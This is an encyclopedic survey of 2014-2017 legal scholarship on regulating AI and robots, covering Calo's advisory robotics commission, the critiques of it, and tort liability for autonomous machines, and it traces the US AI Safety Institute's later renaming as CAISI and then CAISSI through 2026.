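# Legal scholarship on regulating artificial intelligence, 2014 to 2017

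## The field of robotics law and the ideas it started from

Robotics law is the field of legal scholarship on how law should treat machines that sense, decide and act. It draws on tort law (which lets people sue for compensation when they are harmed), the law of government agencies, and the study of the internet, for which several of its first writers were already known. Between 2014 and 2017, a small, mostly American group of these scholars considered who should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and who should pay when a machine that chooses its own actions hurts someone. Their proposals for regulation ranged from an advisory commission to an agency that could keep an algorithm off the market. On the question of who should pay, they proposed solutions ranging from ordinary lawsuits to legal personality for the machine itself, meaning the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue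 and be sued in its own name.

### A small field and where it met

The field's regular conference is We Robot. Michael Froomkin, Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr founded it to get lawyers and engineers thinking early about the conflicts robots would bring, as the journalist Wendy Grossman recounts in *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026). It first met in Miami in April 2012. The programme, University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot 2012* (2012), already contains much of the later agenda, including F. Patrick Hubbard on liability for injuries by "sophisticated robots", Kate Darling on legal rights for social robots, and a panel on military machines.

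Two law reviews then brought the subject to a wider legal readership. The *Washington Law Review* gave its March 2014 issue to a symposium on AI and the law. The five articles, listed in Gallagher Law Library's *UW journals publishing new scholarship* (2014), include work on automated scoring of people and big data in policing, and an essay on liability by David Vladeck, *Machines Without Principals* (2014). The *California Law Review* published Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), which became the field's usual starting point. The review's online companion published a reply by Jack Balkin of Yale, *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015).

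Scherer (2016), a lawyer in private practice, complained in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* of a "dearth of legal scholarship" on how governments might regulate AI, and knew of no work comparing legislatures, agencies and courts as regulators. Scherer conceded in a footnote that work on law and robotics was somewhat further along, citing Calo and Hubbard. The complaint is fair if read narrowly. Legal scholars had been writing about liability for decades. Calo cites a 1981 article by Sam Lehman-Wilzig that considered product liability, the law of dangerous animals and even the law of slavery as models for artificial beings. But far fewer scholars had asked which public body should act before an accident, and with what powers.

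Outside the law schools, some people were more alarmed. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger that machines far more capable than people could escape human control. That October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that he was inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). Scherer quotes the remark near the start of his article. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, released an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the first signatories included Bostrom, Musk, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the three founders of the AI company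 DeepMind. Some of them belonged to what one can call the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, institutes and funders whose main concern is that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe. The version of the letter that Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) printed in *AI Magazine* listed law among the disciplines the research would need. A longer document on research priorities accompanied the letter.

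Most of the lawyers were starting from something much smaller. Calo promised readers that they would find no references to HAL or C3PO.

### One delivery robot and the law that applies to it

In a hypothetical case, a delivery firm operates a small wheeled robot that carries parcels along the pavement. One company built the robot, and another wrote its navigation software. Over thousands of trips, the robot has adjusted its own routes to save time. It then cuts behind a parked van and breaks the leg of a pedestrian who is unloading boxes. Calo uses a similar case, in which an owner sends a robot to deliver a package and it does the job in an unexpected way that badly injures someone.

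The pedestrian would normally begin with a negligence claim, which makes a defendant liable only for failing to take reasonable care. If the delivery firm knew that the brakes were worn and sent the robot out anyway, negligence is easy to show. If the firm maintained the robot properly and followed the maker's instructions, the pedestrian may have no claim against it, however bad the injury.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. American courts have long applied this rule to a few dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to businesses that sell defective products. Calo points out that a casual, non-commercial seller is liable only for negligence, so a pedestrian hit by a hobbyist's home-made robot could be worse off than one hit by a factory model.

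Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers answer for defective products, and the rules depend on what kind of defect the victim can show. A loose cable in this one robot's front sensor is a manufacturing defect, because the unit departs from its own design. If no robot of this model can detect a person who is bending down, and a better sensor layout would have fixed that at reasonable cost, the model has a design defect. If the maker knows that low sun blinds the sensor and doesn't tell the delivery firm, that is a failure to warn. Only the manufacturing defect leads to fully strict liability. For designs and warnings, many courts ask whether the maker's choice was reasonable, which is much of what they would ask in a negligence case.

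Software complicates liability further because product liability traditionally covers tangible things, as Nora Engstrom observes in an essay on 3D printing that Calo draws on. An encyclopedia that is wrong about which mushrooms are poisonous is therefore not considered a defective product. A court might treat navigation code that the delivery firm downloaded separately the same way, though Calo leaves the point open. However, courts have generally let claims proceed when bad software caused physical injury.

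Another difficulty is foreseeability, the test of whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. Nobody instructed the robot to cut behind vans; it learned the manoeuvre on its own. A judge will say that someone could have anticipated a collision with a pedestrian, but might say that nobody could have anticipated this particular manoeuvre, so the outcome depends largely on how broadly the court describes the harm. Strict liability does not remove the problem because, as Calo notes, the victim must still show that the injury was a foreseeable result. Balkin adds that some accident is always foreseeable when a new technology arrives, but that the people the victim could sue may all be unable to foresee when or how it will happen.

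Many people may be responsible for the same injury. Balkin lists the owner, the operator, the retailer, the hardware designer, the designer of the operating system and the programmers. Joint and several liability helps the victim by allowing an injured pedestrian, for example, to recover the whole loss from any one responsible party, such as a delivery firm, which must then recover the others' shares from them. Many American states have limited this rule, and where they have, the victim bears the software company's share of the loss if that company is bankrupt.

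The old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", also helps some victims with proof. A passer-by hit by a barrel falling from a warehouse window need not explain what went wrong inside, since barrels do not usually fall from windows unless someone was careless. But the victim has to show that the defendant had exclusive control of the thing. Calo illustrates how difficult this can be with a hospital where several robotic systems take part in one patient's treatment. Exclusive control of the pavement robot is also in doubt if the software company can change its code overnight.

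Everything described so far is ex post regulation, which applies after harm occurs, mainly through lawsuits. A legislature could also regulate ex ante, before any harm occurs. It could require pre-market approval, which would bar anyone from selling the robot until an agency found it safe and effective. Or it could set up certification, an official finding that the robot meets safety standards, which need not be a condition of sale.

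A federal agency in the United States has only the powers Congress gives it by statute. Depending on the statute, it may write binding rules, license products, inspect factories, order recalls and impose fines, or do little more than study and advise. Calo describes how authority over robots in 2015 followed older categories. The Federal Aviation Administration dealt with drones, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had issued guidance on driverless cars, the Food and Drug Administration approved medical robots, and the workplace safety agency had put out directives on industrial robots as early as 1987. A parcel would change regulators if it moved from a drone to a driverless van, and a delivery robot that travels on the pavement fits none of these categories well. According to Grossman, participants in We Robot's workshops were still puzzling over delivery robots in 2021.

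Calo could cite the *Chevron* decision of 1984, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means. Anyone who wants a new agency for AI today would need Congress to spell out its powers more fully than writers in 2015 had reason to expect.

### Calo on what makes robots different

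Calo came to robots from cyberlaw, the legal scholarship on the internet that developed in the 1990s. In 1996 the judge Frank Easterbrook told early cyberlaw scholars that they might as well study "the law of the horse." He argued that many cases deal with horse sales, veterinary care or people kicked by horses, but that studying them together teaches no general principle. Lawrence Lessig answered in 1999 that studying the internet did teach one, which is that software can constrain people as effectively as legal rules do.

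Robotics faces the same challenge. Under Calo's test, a technology is "exceptional" if bringing it into ordinary life requires systematic changes to law or legal institutions, beyond a few new statutes, to preserve an existing balance of values or replace it where necessary. Railways arguably passed this test because they helped turn negligence into a general measure of liability, and so did radio, for which the United States created a new federal commission in the 1920s.

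Calo defines a robot as an artificial object or system that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world, each to at least some degree. A laptop with a camera senses and processes but does not act, while a remote-controlled car acts but relies on a person for the processing. Merely providing information does not count as acting. Calo treats these abilities as a continuum. His example at the edge is a room with a projected human figure that talks to visitors, has a line of credit and can order takeaway food. He thinks it would be "somewhat arbitrary purism" to deny that such a system acts.

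Within this definition he picks out embodiment, emergence and social valence as the qualities that matter to law. (Drafts from 2014 have "social meaning" for the last of these.)

The argument from embodiment starts from two protections that American law gave the computer industry. Courts refused to hold software companies liable for purely economic losses, so nobody thinks of suing Microsoft when a word processor loses a manuscript. In 1996 Congress also shielded internet platforms from liability for much of what their users say. Both protections made sense because only information was at stake. A robot runs on the same sort of code, with many authors and unpredictable interactions, but it can physically injure people. The rule on economic loss does not cover physical injury, and Calo expects Congress to find it hard to grant robot makers an immunity like the platforms'. He says that robots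 combine freely flowing data with physical force "arguably for the first time". The "arguably" is needed because, as he acknowledges in a footnote, 3D printing and synthetic biology do so as well.

Emergent behaviour is behaviour, useful or harmful, that a machine's makers and operators could not predict in detail. Calo prefers the term to "autonomy", which suggests that the machine forms intentions. Engineers want emergence because it can produce solutions that no person would have thought of. *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, Calo's 2014 white paper for Brookings, gives the example of a warehouse system that Amazon bought precisely because it did not arrange goods the way a human would. Criminal law and tort law both assign blame according to what someone intended or could have foreseen, so Calo fears that emergence will lead to a growing number of victims without perpetrators.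 He argues that operators will overuse such machines if they never have to pay for the harm, but may leave useful ones unused if they fear unlimited liability.

Social valence refers to people's tendency to respond to robots as if a person were there. Calo cites a report of an American soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a damaged robot, and a Stanford experiment in which the more human a robot looked, the more of the blame for failure people shared with it. Such reactions could matter legally, because American courts compensate people injured while rescuing another person but not while rescuing their belongings, including pets. If passers-by predictably jump into the road to save a delivery robot with a friendly face, a court will have to decide which rule applies. Calo also mentions the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who thinks the effect is overrated.

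Calo draws on these qualities to suggest some possible systematic changes. Criminal law might add a minor offence of deploying a machine capable of a specific harm, which would apply if that harm then happened. Tort law might rely less on foreseeability and more on managing overall risk, as environmental and financial regulation already do. The federal government might need a robotics commission, which at first would only advise.

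### Doctorow's and Balkin's objections

Calo's draft circulated a year before the article appeared. Boing Boing's *Robots and the law* (2014) printed the abstract in March 2014, and within a month the writer Cory Doctorow published a newspaper column titled "Why it is not possible to regulate robots".

Doctorow summarised the case on his own site in *Why I don't believe in robots* (2014). He argues that a robot is a machine like a sewing machine or a shotgun, and that software running on a general-purpose computer makes it a robot. Its legal problems are therefore a subset of the problems of computers and networks. Whether those problems involve 3D-printed guns, copied music or unapproved phone apps, Doctorow argues that they keep coming down to the question of how to stop a computer from carrying out instructions that its owner wants it to carry out, and his practical answer is "we can't".

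This objection is serious against rules that require makers to build limits into their robots. If a statute orders makers to build a speed limit into every delivery robot, some owners will load software that removes it. The objection is much weaker against liability, because a pedestrian's claim for a broken leg does not depend on anyone having made the accident impossible. It also does not fully answer Calo's point about embodiment. In 2014, much of computer law consisted of protections for software companies, and Calo argues that those protections do not suit machines that injure people.

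Balkin, a constitutional scholar, admires Calo's account of the problems but rejects the theory behind it. He argues that no feature of a technology is legally essential, because what matters about a technology depends on how people use it, and uses change. In 1991 a lawyer might have said that the internet was essentially anonymous and unaffected by borders. By 1999 states and companies had shown that they could filter and monitor it, and by 2008 its most striking feature seemed to be how easily it let strangers organise. On this view, Calo's list of the internet's qualities reflects hindsight after twenty years of social and technical change.

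He then applies this to robots. Computers have always had bodies that can cause injury, as when a laptop falls and breaks someone's toe, but lawyers worry about harm that comes from programming. Physical harm stands out only because judges and legislators had already limited liability for the other kinds. Had they decided otherwise in the 1990s, embodiment would look less special. Balkin also notes that several of Calo's own examples of emergence have no body, including trading programs that can destabilise a securities market. This matters because a market crash can do more damage than a runaway parcel cart. Balkin therefore declines to draw a sharp line between robots and AI agents, his term for software that acts without a body, and expects the boundary to blur.

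Balkin agrees that "emergence" is a better word than "autonomy", but adds a second source for it. Machines surprise their makers because they learn, and also because many people build them in layers, with updates, plug-ins and data constantly arriving from elsewhere. He expects companies to be opportunistic about this, stressing their control of a system when it produces something valuable and its unpredictability when it causes harm.

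In place of social valence, Balkin proposes the "substitution effect": people treat robots and AI agents as stand-ins for humans or animals, but only for certain purposes and only while it suits them. A government may prefer robot soldiers because losing them does not mean losing human lives. A patient may blame the surgical robot for a botched operation. Speech can prompt this substitution as easily as movement can, so the effect extends to software. Balkin argues that the machine always stands between people, and that the legal question is how to divide rights and duties among those people. A pedestrian who encounters a delivery robot, for example, is really dealing with the delivery firm and its suppliers.

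### A robot, an algorithm or a use

These questions of method have practical consequences, because any statute has to define what it governs. When Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011, it defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that, as Calo's white paper recounts, cars with ordinary crash-avoidance systems would have fallen under heavy obligations. The legislature had to write a new definition. Most drone laws, by contrast, were too narrow. They covered only unmanned aircraft, so the police were still free to use a camera-carrying robot that climbs walls.

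A law about the pavement robot could govern robots, algorithms or a particular use. A law on robots can set standards for brakes, sensors and weight, but it will not cover a scheduling program at head office that rewards dangerous short cuts. A law on algorithms will cover that program, but it will also apply to the robot's navigation code when it is used in vans and warehouses, and so burden harmless applications. A law on the delivery of goods on public pavements would treat a robot and a remotely driven cart alike. Rules for a particular use suit known dangers, but they work poorly for a system that its owner can turn to purposes nobody listed.

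Calo's approach has an institutional advantage. If drones, driverless cars and surgical robots raise related problems, the same experts can study them together, and an agency can apply what it learns about one to the others. But Balkin's approach has held up better as an account of where the legal problems lie. The most prominent AI systems in public life in the 2020s were chatbots, which answer in words and barely count as robots under Calo's definition. The software agents that followed are closer to Calo's example of a room that orders takeaway food, which he was unsure how to classify.

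But Balkin does not define what a statute would regulate, and replacing "robot" with "artificial intelligence" does not solve that problem. Scherer found no definition of AI that experts agreed on, and the leading textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, listed eight. The reform proposals of these years therefore differ in what they would regulate as well as how. Calo proposed a commission to advise on robotics, Scherer proposed an agency to certify AI systems, and the legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed an agency for algorithms.

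## Calo's advisory robotics commission and other bodies without enforcement powers

Calo's proposal would have given government less power than any other reform proposed in these years. His Brookings white paper of September 2014 proposes a Federal Robotics Commission that would understand robots and give advice about them but could not issue orders. Calo calls the idea a thought experiment and supports it only tentatively.

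Calo starts with a problem at the Department of Transportation. Toyota drivers had alleged that their cars accelerated unexpectedly, causing deaths and injuries. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, but other experts suspected the software, and Congress told the department to look for electronic causes. NHTSA had nobody who could work out how a modern car's software and hardware interact. It eventually turned to NASA, whose engineers build machines that operate semi-autonomously on other planets. After NASA reported in February 2011, the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, announced that there was no electronic cause.

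NASA's engineers were more careful than LaHood, writing that their failure to find proof of an electronic cause did not show one was impossible. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after an expert witness described faults in the throttle software. Calo does not discuss the verdict, but it helps his argument, since the jurors had to choose between the two sides' experts without a neutral adviser. Calo argues that NASA can occasionally spare its best people to look at a car, but regulators can't rely on that once such machines are common.

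### The evidence of piecemeal policy

Calo describes American policy on robots as "hopelessly piecemeal", with agencies, states and courts each learning alone. He cites Nevada's faulty definition of an autonomous vehicle as an avoidable mistake by legislators. He expects harder problems once driverless cars are on the road. They should greatly reduce deaths overall, but they may cause a few accidents that no human driver would. A car might be better than any person at avoiding a shopping trolley or a pushchair, but still choose wrongly when it meets both at once. Calo fears that a single headline about such a crash could end autonomous driving in the United States and so push deaths back up.

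The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first avoided the question of drone privacy, saying that its expertise was in safety. It took up privacy formally only after heavy outside pressure. It also struggled to say which machines it should regulate. Operators of small, low-flying drones said that theirs were no different from a hobbyist's model aeroplane, while Amazon worried that the agency's plans would rule out the autonomous navigation it needed for deliveries. According to Calo, the FAA refused Amazon because it did not know what to tell the company.

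The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had a similar difficulty with trading algorithms. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the stock market lost a significant share of its value within minutes, and Calo saw the SEC as no closer to a solution four years later. He also imagines a program that learns to predict sudden rises in share prices. Its users feed it data that looks harmless, which it combines into what the law would otherwise treat as inside information. Insider trading rules require a trader to be aware of using such information, so prosecutors might have nobody to charge.

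The least familiar example is cognitive radio, in which radios choose their own frequency and power. Such a radio could use an emergency frequency while nobody else was using it, which would relieve a shortage of bandwidth. It could also drown out an ambulance crew if it malfunctioned, or if a hacker falsified its location so that it operated in San Francisco as if it were in the mountains of Colorado. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had been studying the technology for ten years. Engineers told it the safeguards were feasible, while existing users such as the Navy said the risk of interference was still too high.

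Surgical robots show the opposite fault. Some critics thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved them too quickly by treating robotic surgery as a version of keyhole surgery. The lawsuits that followed seemed to concern the differences between the two. For instance, when a robot glitches, the surgical team has to switch to operating by hand, which keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer.

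Calo's evidence for a commission is strongest where officials misunderstood a machine, and weaker where they lacked a mandate or faced a conflict of interests. A few engineers could have told Nevada's legislators that their definition covered ordinary cars, and could have told the FDA how the robot differed from the older instruments. But the FAA neglected privacy partly because it saw its job as safety, and better engineers would not have changed that. An adviser could have told the FCC how likely interference was, but someone would still have had to decide whether the Navy or the makers of new radios should bear the risk.

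### A small staff with six tasks

The commission would start with a handful of engineers and computer scientists working beside lawyers and policy experts. Calo wants it to recruit the "best and brightest", as NASA does, and thinks that a decent salary and the appeal of robotics would bring them in. (A footnote asks readers to consider how cool it would be to tell people that they worked there.) It would have six tasks:

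- Channel federal money into basic research on robotics.
- Attract skilled technologists who might otherwise be reluctant to work for the government.
- Advise other federal agencies, including the Department of Transportation on driverless cars, the SEC on trading algorithms and the FDA on medical robots.
- Advise federal, state and local lawmakers.
- Bring together companies, officials, academics and campaign groups, from the United States and abroad, to discuss the effects of robotics and AI.
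- File *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court") briefs, in which someone who is not a party to a case offers the judges information or arguments, where a case involves complex interactions between software and hardware.

Calo rejected an enforcement agency because he considered robotics outside factories and the military a young technology whose dangers did not yet call for specific rules, let alone a presumption against using robots. He had argued earlier that makers of "open" robots, which owners can adapt with their own software, should be immune from lawsuits over what those owners do. But he did not think regulation always holds back innovation. Google, for example, lobbied Nevada for a law on driverless cars, presumably because it preferred clear rules to doubt about whether its cars were legal.

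Firms would therefore have no direct reason to obey the commission, but they would pay attention to it because a regulator, a legislature or a judge might act on its advice. This works for a surgical robot, since the FDA can keep one off the market. It works less well for the pavement delivery robot, because the commission could advise a city council about it but there would be no federal regulator to act on the advice.

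### Existing bodies and the fear of a growing one

Within weeks, robotics specialists asked whether Calo had overlooked existing government work. Frank Tobe, who published *The Robot Report*, complained in Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) that Calo's paper left out the National Robotics Initiative, two congressional caucuses, the coordination work of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and a national roadmap for robotics. He wrote that these efforts were slowly influencing government planning and funding, and that it would be a waste to work separately from them. The omission matters most for research money, which the government was already handing out, and much less for courts and safety regulators, because a funding programme doesn't give judges technical advice on questions such as how a throttle works.

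Andra Keay, the head of the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, was more sympathetic. In Robohub's *A call for debate on robot policy* (2014), she argued that a single central agency would be insufficient because robots will be used in almost every field, each with its own regulators. She still recommended a US robotics commission while the field was young, and suggested that a division of NASA might fill that role. Calo would probably have accepted her first point, since he intended his commission to inform other agencies without reducing their powers.

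Calo had anticipated part of this criticism. He concedes that OSTP, the Congressional Research Service or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could hold the necessary expertise. OSTP had for a time employed a leading roboticist, Vijay Kumar of the University of Pennsylvania. But Calo argues that spreading experts over several bodies would make less sense as robots became more important. He also thinks it would be awkward for a body that advises on one subject, such as standards, or serves one client, such as Congress, to become everyone's adviser. He writes that existing institutions could manage "in theory", but in practice he would start again with a new mandate.

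The libertarian magazine Reason had the opposite worry. Its article *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* predicts that the commissioners would seek bigger budgets and more power whatever Calo intended, and would do to robots what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had done to nuclear power. Calo partly concedes the prediction but disagrees that the outcome would be bad. If robotics became as important as cars or railways, he says, the country would want "the kernel of an agency" that could later regulate it.

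The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could license reactors from the day it opened in 1975, so it is a poor example of an adviser turning into a regulator. Congress created it by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which critics distrusted because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. That history suggests a different problem with Calo's design, since his commission would fund robotics while advising other agencies on its dangers.

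One of Calo's footnotes also contains a counterexample. The Office of Technology Assessment, which he says might have been particularly helpful on robotics, advised Congress for more than twenty years and never gained power over any company. Congress closed it in 1995, as politicians can easily do with a body that only gives advice.

### Coordinating committees and nudges

Calo wanted a government agency. Other writers thought government was too slow to take the lead and proposed relying mainly on "soft law", meaning generally unenforceable commitments such as codes of conduct, voluntary standards and certification schemes.

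In *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2013), Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, first suggested a coordinating committee for each emerging technology. *Coordinating Technology Governance* (2015), their article in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, develops the idea and lists Calo's commission among several similar proposals. They describe a problem of too many uncoordinated efforts. Nanotechnology alone had more than a dozen significant soft-law schemes, in addition to the work of federal agencies, universities and standards bodies, and nobody was responsible for coordinating them.

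A governance coordination committee would first survey the rules and voluntary programmes that already applied to a technology, looking for gaps and overlaps. It would then bring companies, agencies and critics together to fill the gaps. A committee on drones, for example, might point out that the FAA's rules did not cover privacy, and consult industry and legislators about who should oversee it and who should pay. It could recommend legislation only if soft law was impossible or insufficient. It would also publish reports to tell journalists and the public which dangers were close and which were speculative. Marchant and Wallach proposed AI and robotics as one of the first trials. They wrote that no agency had jurisdiction over the risks of AI, and that opinions had not yet hardened as they had over genetically modified food.

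Marchant and Wallach argue that firms would have a practical reason to take part because the committee could tell them early which uses of a technology the public was likely to accept. If an industry declined to police itself, the committee could threaten to ask the legislature for a law and warn that the law would probably be more bureaucratic and harder to adapt. Marchant and Wallach expect legislators to listen because the committee would already have looked for gentler solutions.

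A company that expects Congress to do nothing can disregard that threat and ignore the committee. Marchant and Wallach acknowledge a further difficulty, that a committee needs credibility to gain influence and influence to gain credibility. They suggest that respected retired leaders could get one started. The precedents they cite suggest that such a committee might not last long. The International Council on Nanotechnology charged its industry members $50,000 a year, which made some campaign groups reluctant to join, and was no longer active by 2015. Foundation-style projects on food biotechnology and nanotechnology ended in 2007 and 2011. The idea continued mainly in publications. Marchant and Wallach contributed a later model for governing AI and robotics to The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation*, and *Beyond Cost‐Benefit Analysis in the Governance of Synthetic Biology*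 recommends committees of this kind for engineered organisms.

In *Nudging Robots*, Guihot, Matthew and Suzor (2017) propose no new body. They say that public regulators are short of resources while technology companies have grown more powerful, so industry has begun to write its own codes. They want governments to begin by nudging AI developers, which means signalling what government expects of them. Regulators would then take part in the industry's work, learn how its systems operate, sort the applications by risk and regulate the riskiest first. They think the problems that existing applications already cause are enough to justify this approach, and they do not rely on fears that AI could end humanity.

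Firms would respond to these nudges because the body issuing them could later write binding rules. This gives Guihot and colleagues' proposal an advantage over Calo's commission, which would always need someone else to act. But a regulator that learns by taking part depends on what companies choose to show it, and may gradually come to share their view of the risks. Signals are weaker still when the regulator does not take part at all. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. According to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

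### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

Congress never created a robotics commission. The nearest American equivalent came nine years after Calo's paper and deals mostly with AI models rather than robots. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, and the first budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The institute was to test AI models, publish safety guidance and coordinate the people working on safety, according to Longterm Wiki. It could not force companies to hand over models, so it relied on voluntary agreements. The government had given the work to one of the bodies that Calo thought could do it only in theory.

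On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new centre in its title as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The new name dropped the word "safety", but much of the work continued. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission. According to SSTI, a group that follows innovation policy, the centre would still help develop voluntary standards and reach voluntary agreements with developers.

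The centre then had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, held the post for less than a week in the spring of 2026 (24matins, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet (*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

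By October it had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a White House campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who had said "AI" during a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights.

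Under the current mission list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. It evaluates models for abilities that could threaten national security, especially in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, and looks for hidden weaknesses in systems from rival countries. It also has a part in the administration's voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before release. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the following month.

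For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the centre up to $10 million, the same amount as its first budget and about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The centre remains smaller than the empire Reason predicted, although a role in testing products before release is closer to a regulator's work than anything on Calo's list. In June the House science committee voted unanimously to put the centre into law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient". He proposed one amendment to provide $100 million and another to remove the bill's cap on how many critical technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both.

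### Calo's tasks in 2026

Of the functions on Calo's list, the one CAISSI fulfils most is advising other agencies. It works on evaluation methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence services. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first test from its partnership with the centre, which is meant to help government agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But this advice mostly concerns national security. The mission list does not mention NHTSA, the FAA, the FDA or the SEC, the regulators whose difficulties made up most of Calo's evidence.

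NIST has also brought people together, which Calo doubted a standards body would do comfortably. The AI Safety Institute's consortium had more than 200 members at its launch in February 2024 and more than 280 by December. NIST has since announced a consortium with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI. The centre's international role is narrower than the open discussion Calo wanted, because it is instructed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

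Its record on recruiting technologists is poor. Calo assumed that interesting work and a decent salary would be enough to attract them, but an expert who has both can still be dismissed in the first week. Research funding remains with other bodies. On the same day it approved the CAISI bill, the House committee voted 29 to 0 to give a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that offers researchers and students computing power and data.

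The centre's listed missions do not include advising lawmakers, and Congress has had difficulty getting even its findings. In August 2026 members began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, which had let legislators and the public see its test results. The centre still offers developers guidance on testing. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using a model, and the centre has published practices for dealing with incidents during training and testing.

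The mission list also omits friend-of-the-court briefs. A unit of the Commerce Department would normally need the Justice Department to speak for it in court, so the standalone agency that Calo proposed would have a practical advantage. Judges and juries in cases about AI still depend largely on the experts the two sides hire, as the jurors in the Toyota case did.

Calo also wanted the adviser to be neutral. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to the national cyber director and to the head of OSTP, the White House science office that Calo had considered for the advisory role in 2014 but decided against. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.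 Some critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

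## Scherer's certifying agency backed by tort law

Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Like Calo's commission, it would have no power to ban products. Companies could have ignored Calo's commission without financial consequences, but ignoring Scherer's agency would expose them to greater liability. A person injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence to win damages, while the makers, sellers and operators of an uncertified system would be strictly liable for the harm it did. Scherer first posted the article online in May 2015, and the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published it in the spring of 2016.

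### Defining artificial intelligence

Scherer thought AI was unusually hard to define because people define intelligence by comparison with themselves, and the standard keeps changing. Chess was once a test of machine intelligence, but when computers mastered it, people decided that playing chess was not a sign of intelligence.

By 2016 researchers mostly defined AI as machines that work towards goals. Scherer doubted that regulators could use this definition. In ordinary speech a goal implies an intention, and whether a machine can have intentions is a question for philosophers. If a goal is any end that somebody can state, even a stamping machine in a factory has one. A definition based on rational action would cover harmless chess programs and miss a system that is dangerous because it acts irrationally. For his own article Scherer used a definition he called "blissfully circular", under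 which AI means machines that do things that would require intelligence if a human did them. He left the legal definition to his proposed agency, which would revise it periodically. The legislature would have to ratify each version, because the definition would set the limits of the agency's power.

The Irish legal scholar John Danaher, who discussed the article in two posts for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, thought the problem was less serious than Scherer suggested, because governments already regulate energy, medicine and transport, though all three terms are vague. He would put a broad definition in the statute and let regulators decide what deserves their attention. Legislators have since done roughly that. California's SB 813, a 2026 law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), defines AI as a machine-based system that can infer from its input, "for explicit or implicit objectives",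 how to generate outputs that influence its surroundings. This is close to the goal-based definition that Scherer distrusted, and it covers many harmless programs.

### Discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque

Scherer's larger worry was how developers build AI. In the twentieth century, the technologies that put the public at risk were typically facilities such as nuclear plants and chemical works. Building one took a large company, a visible site and an on-site workforce, so regulators had little trouble finding out who was responsible.

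AI development can be *discreet*, meaning it needs little visible infrastructure. Anyone with a fairly modern computer and an internet connection can contribute from a garage or a dorm room. Development can also be *diffuse*, with people in many places working on the same component. Scherer's example is scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code that users had modified more than 18,000 times by April 2015. On a single day that month, people in Switzerland, France, India and the United States changed the code.

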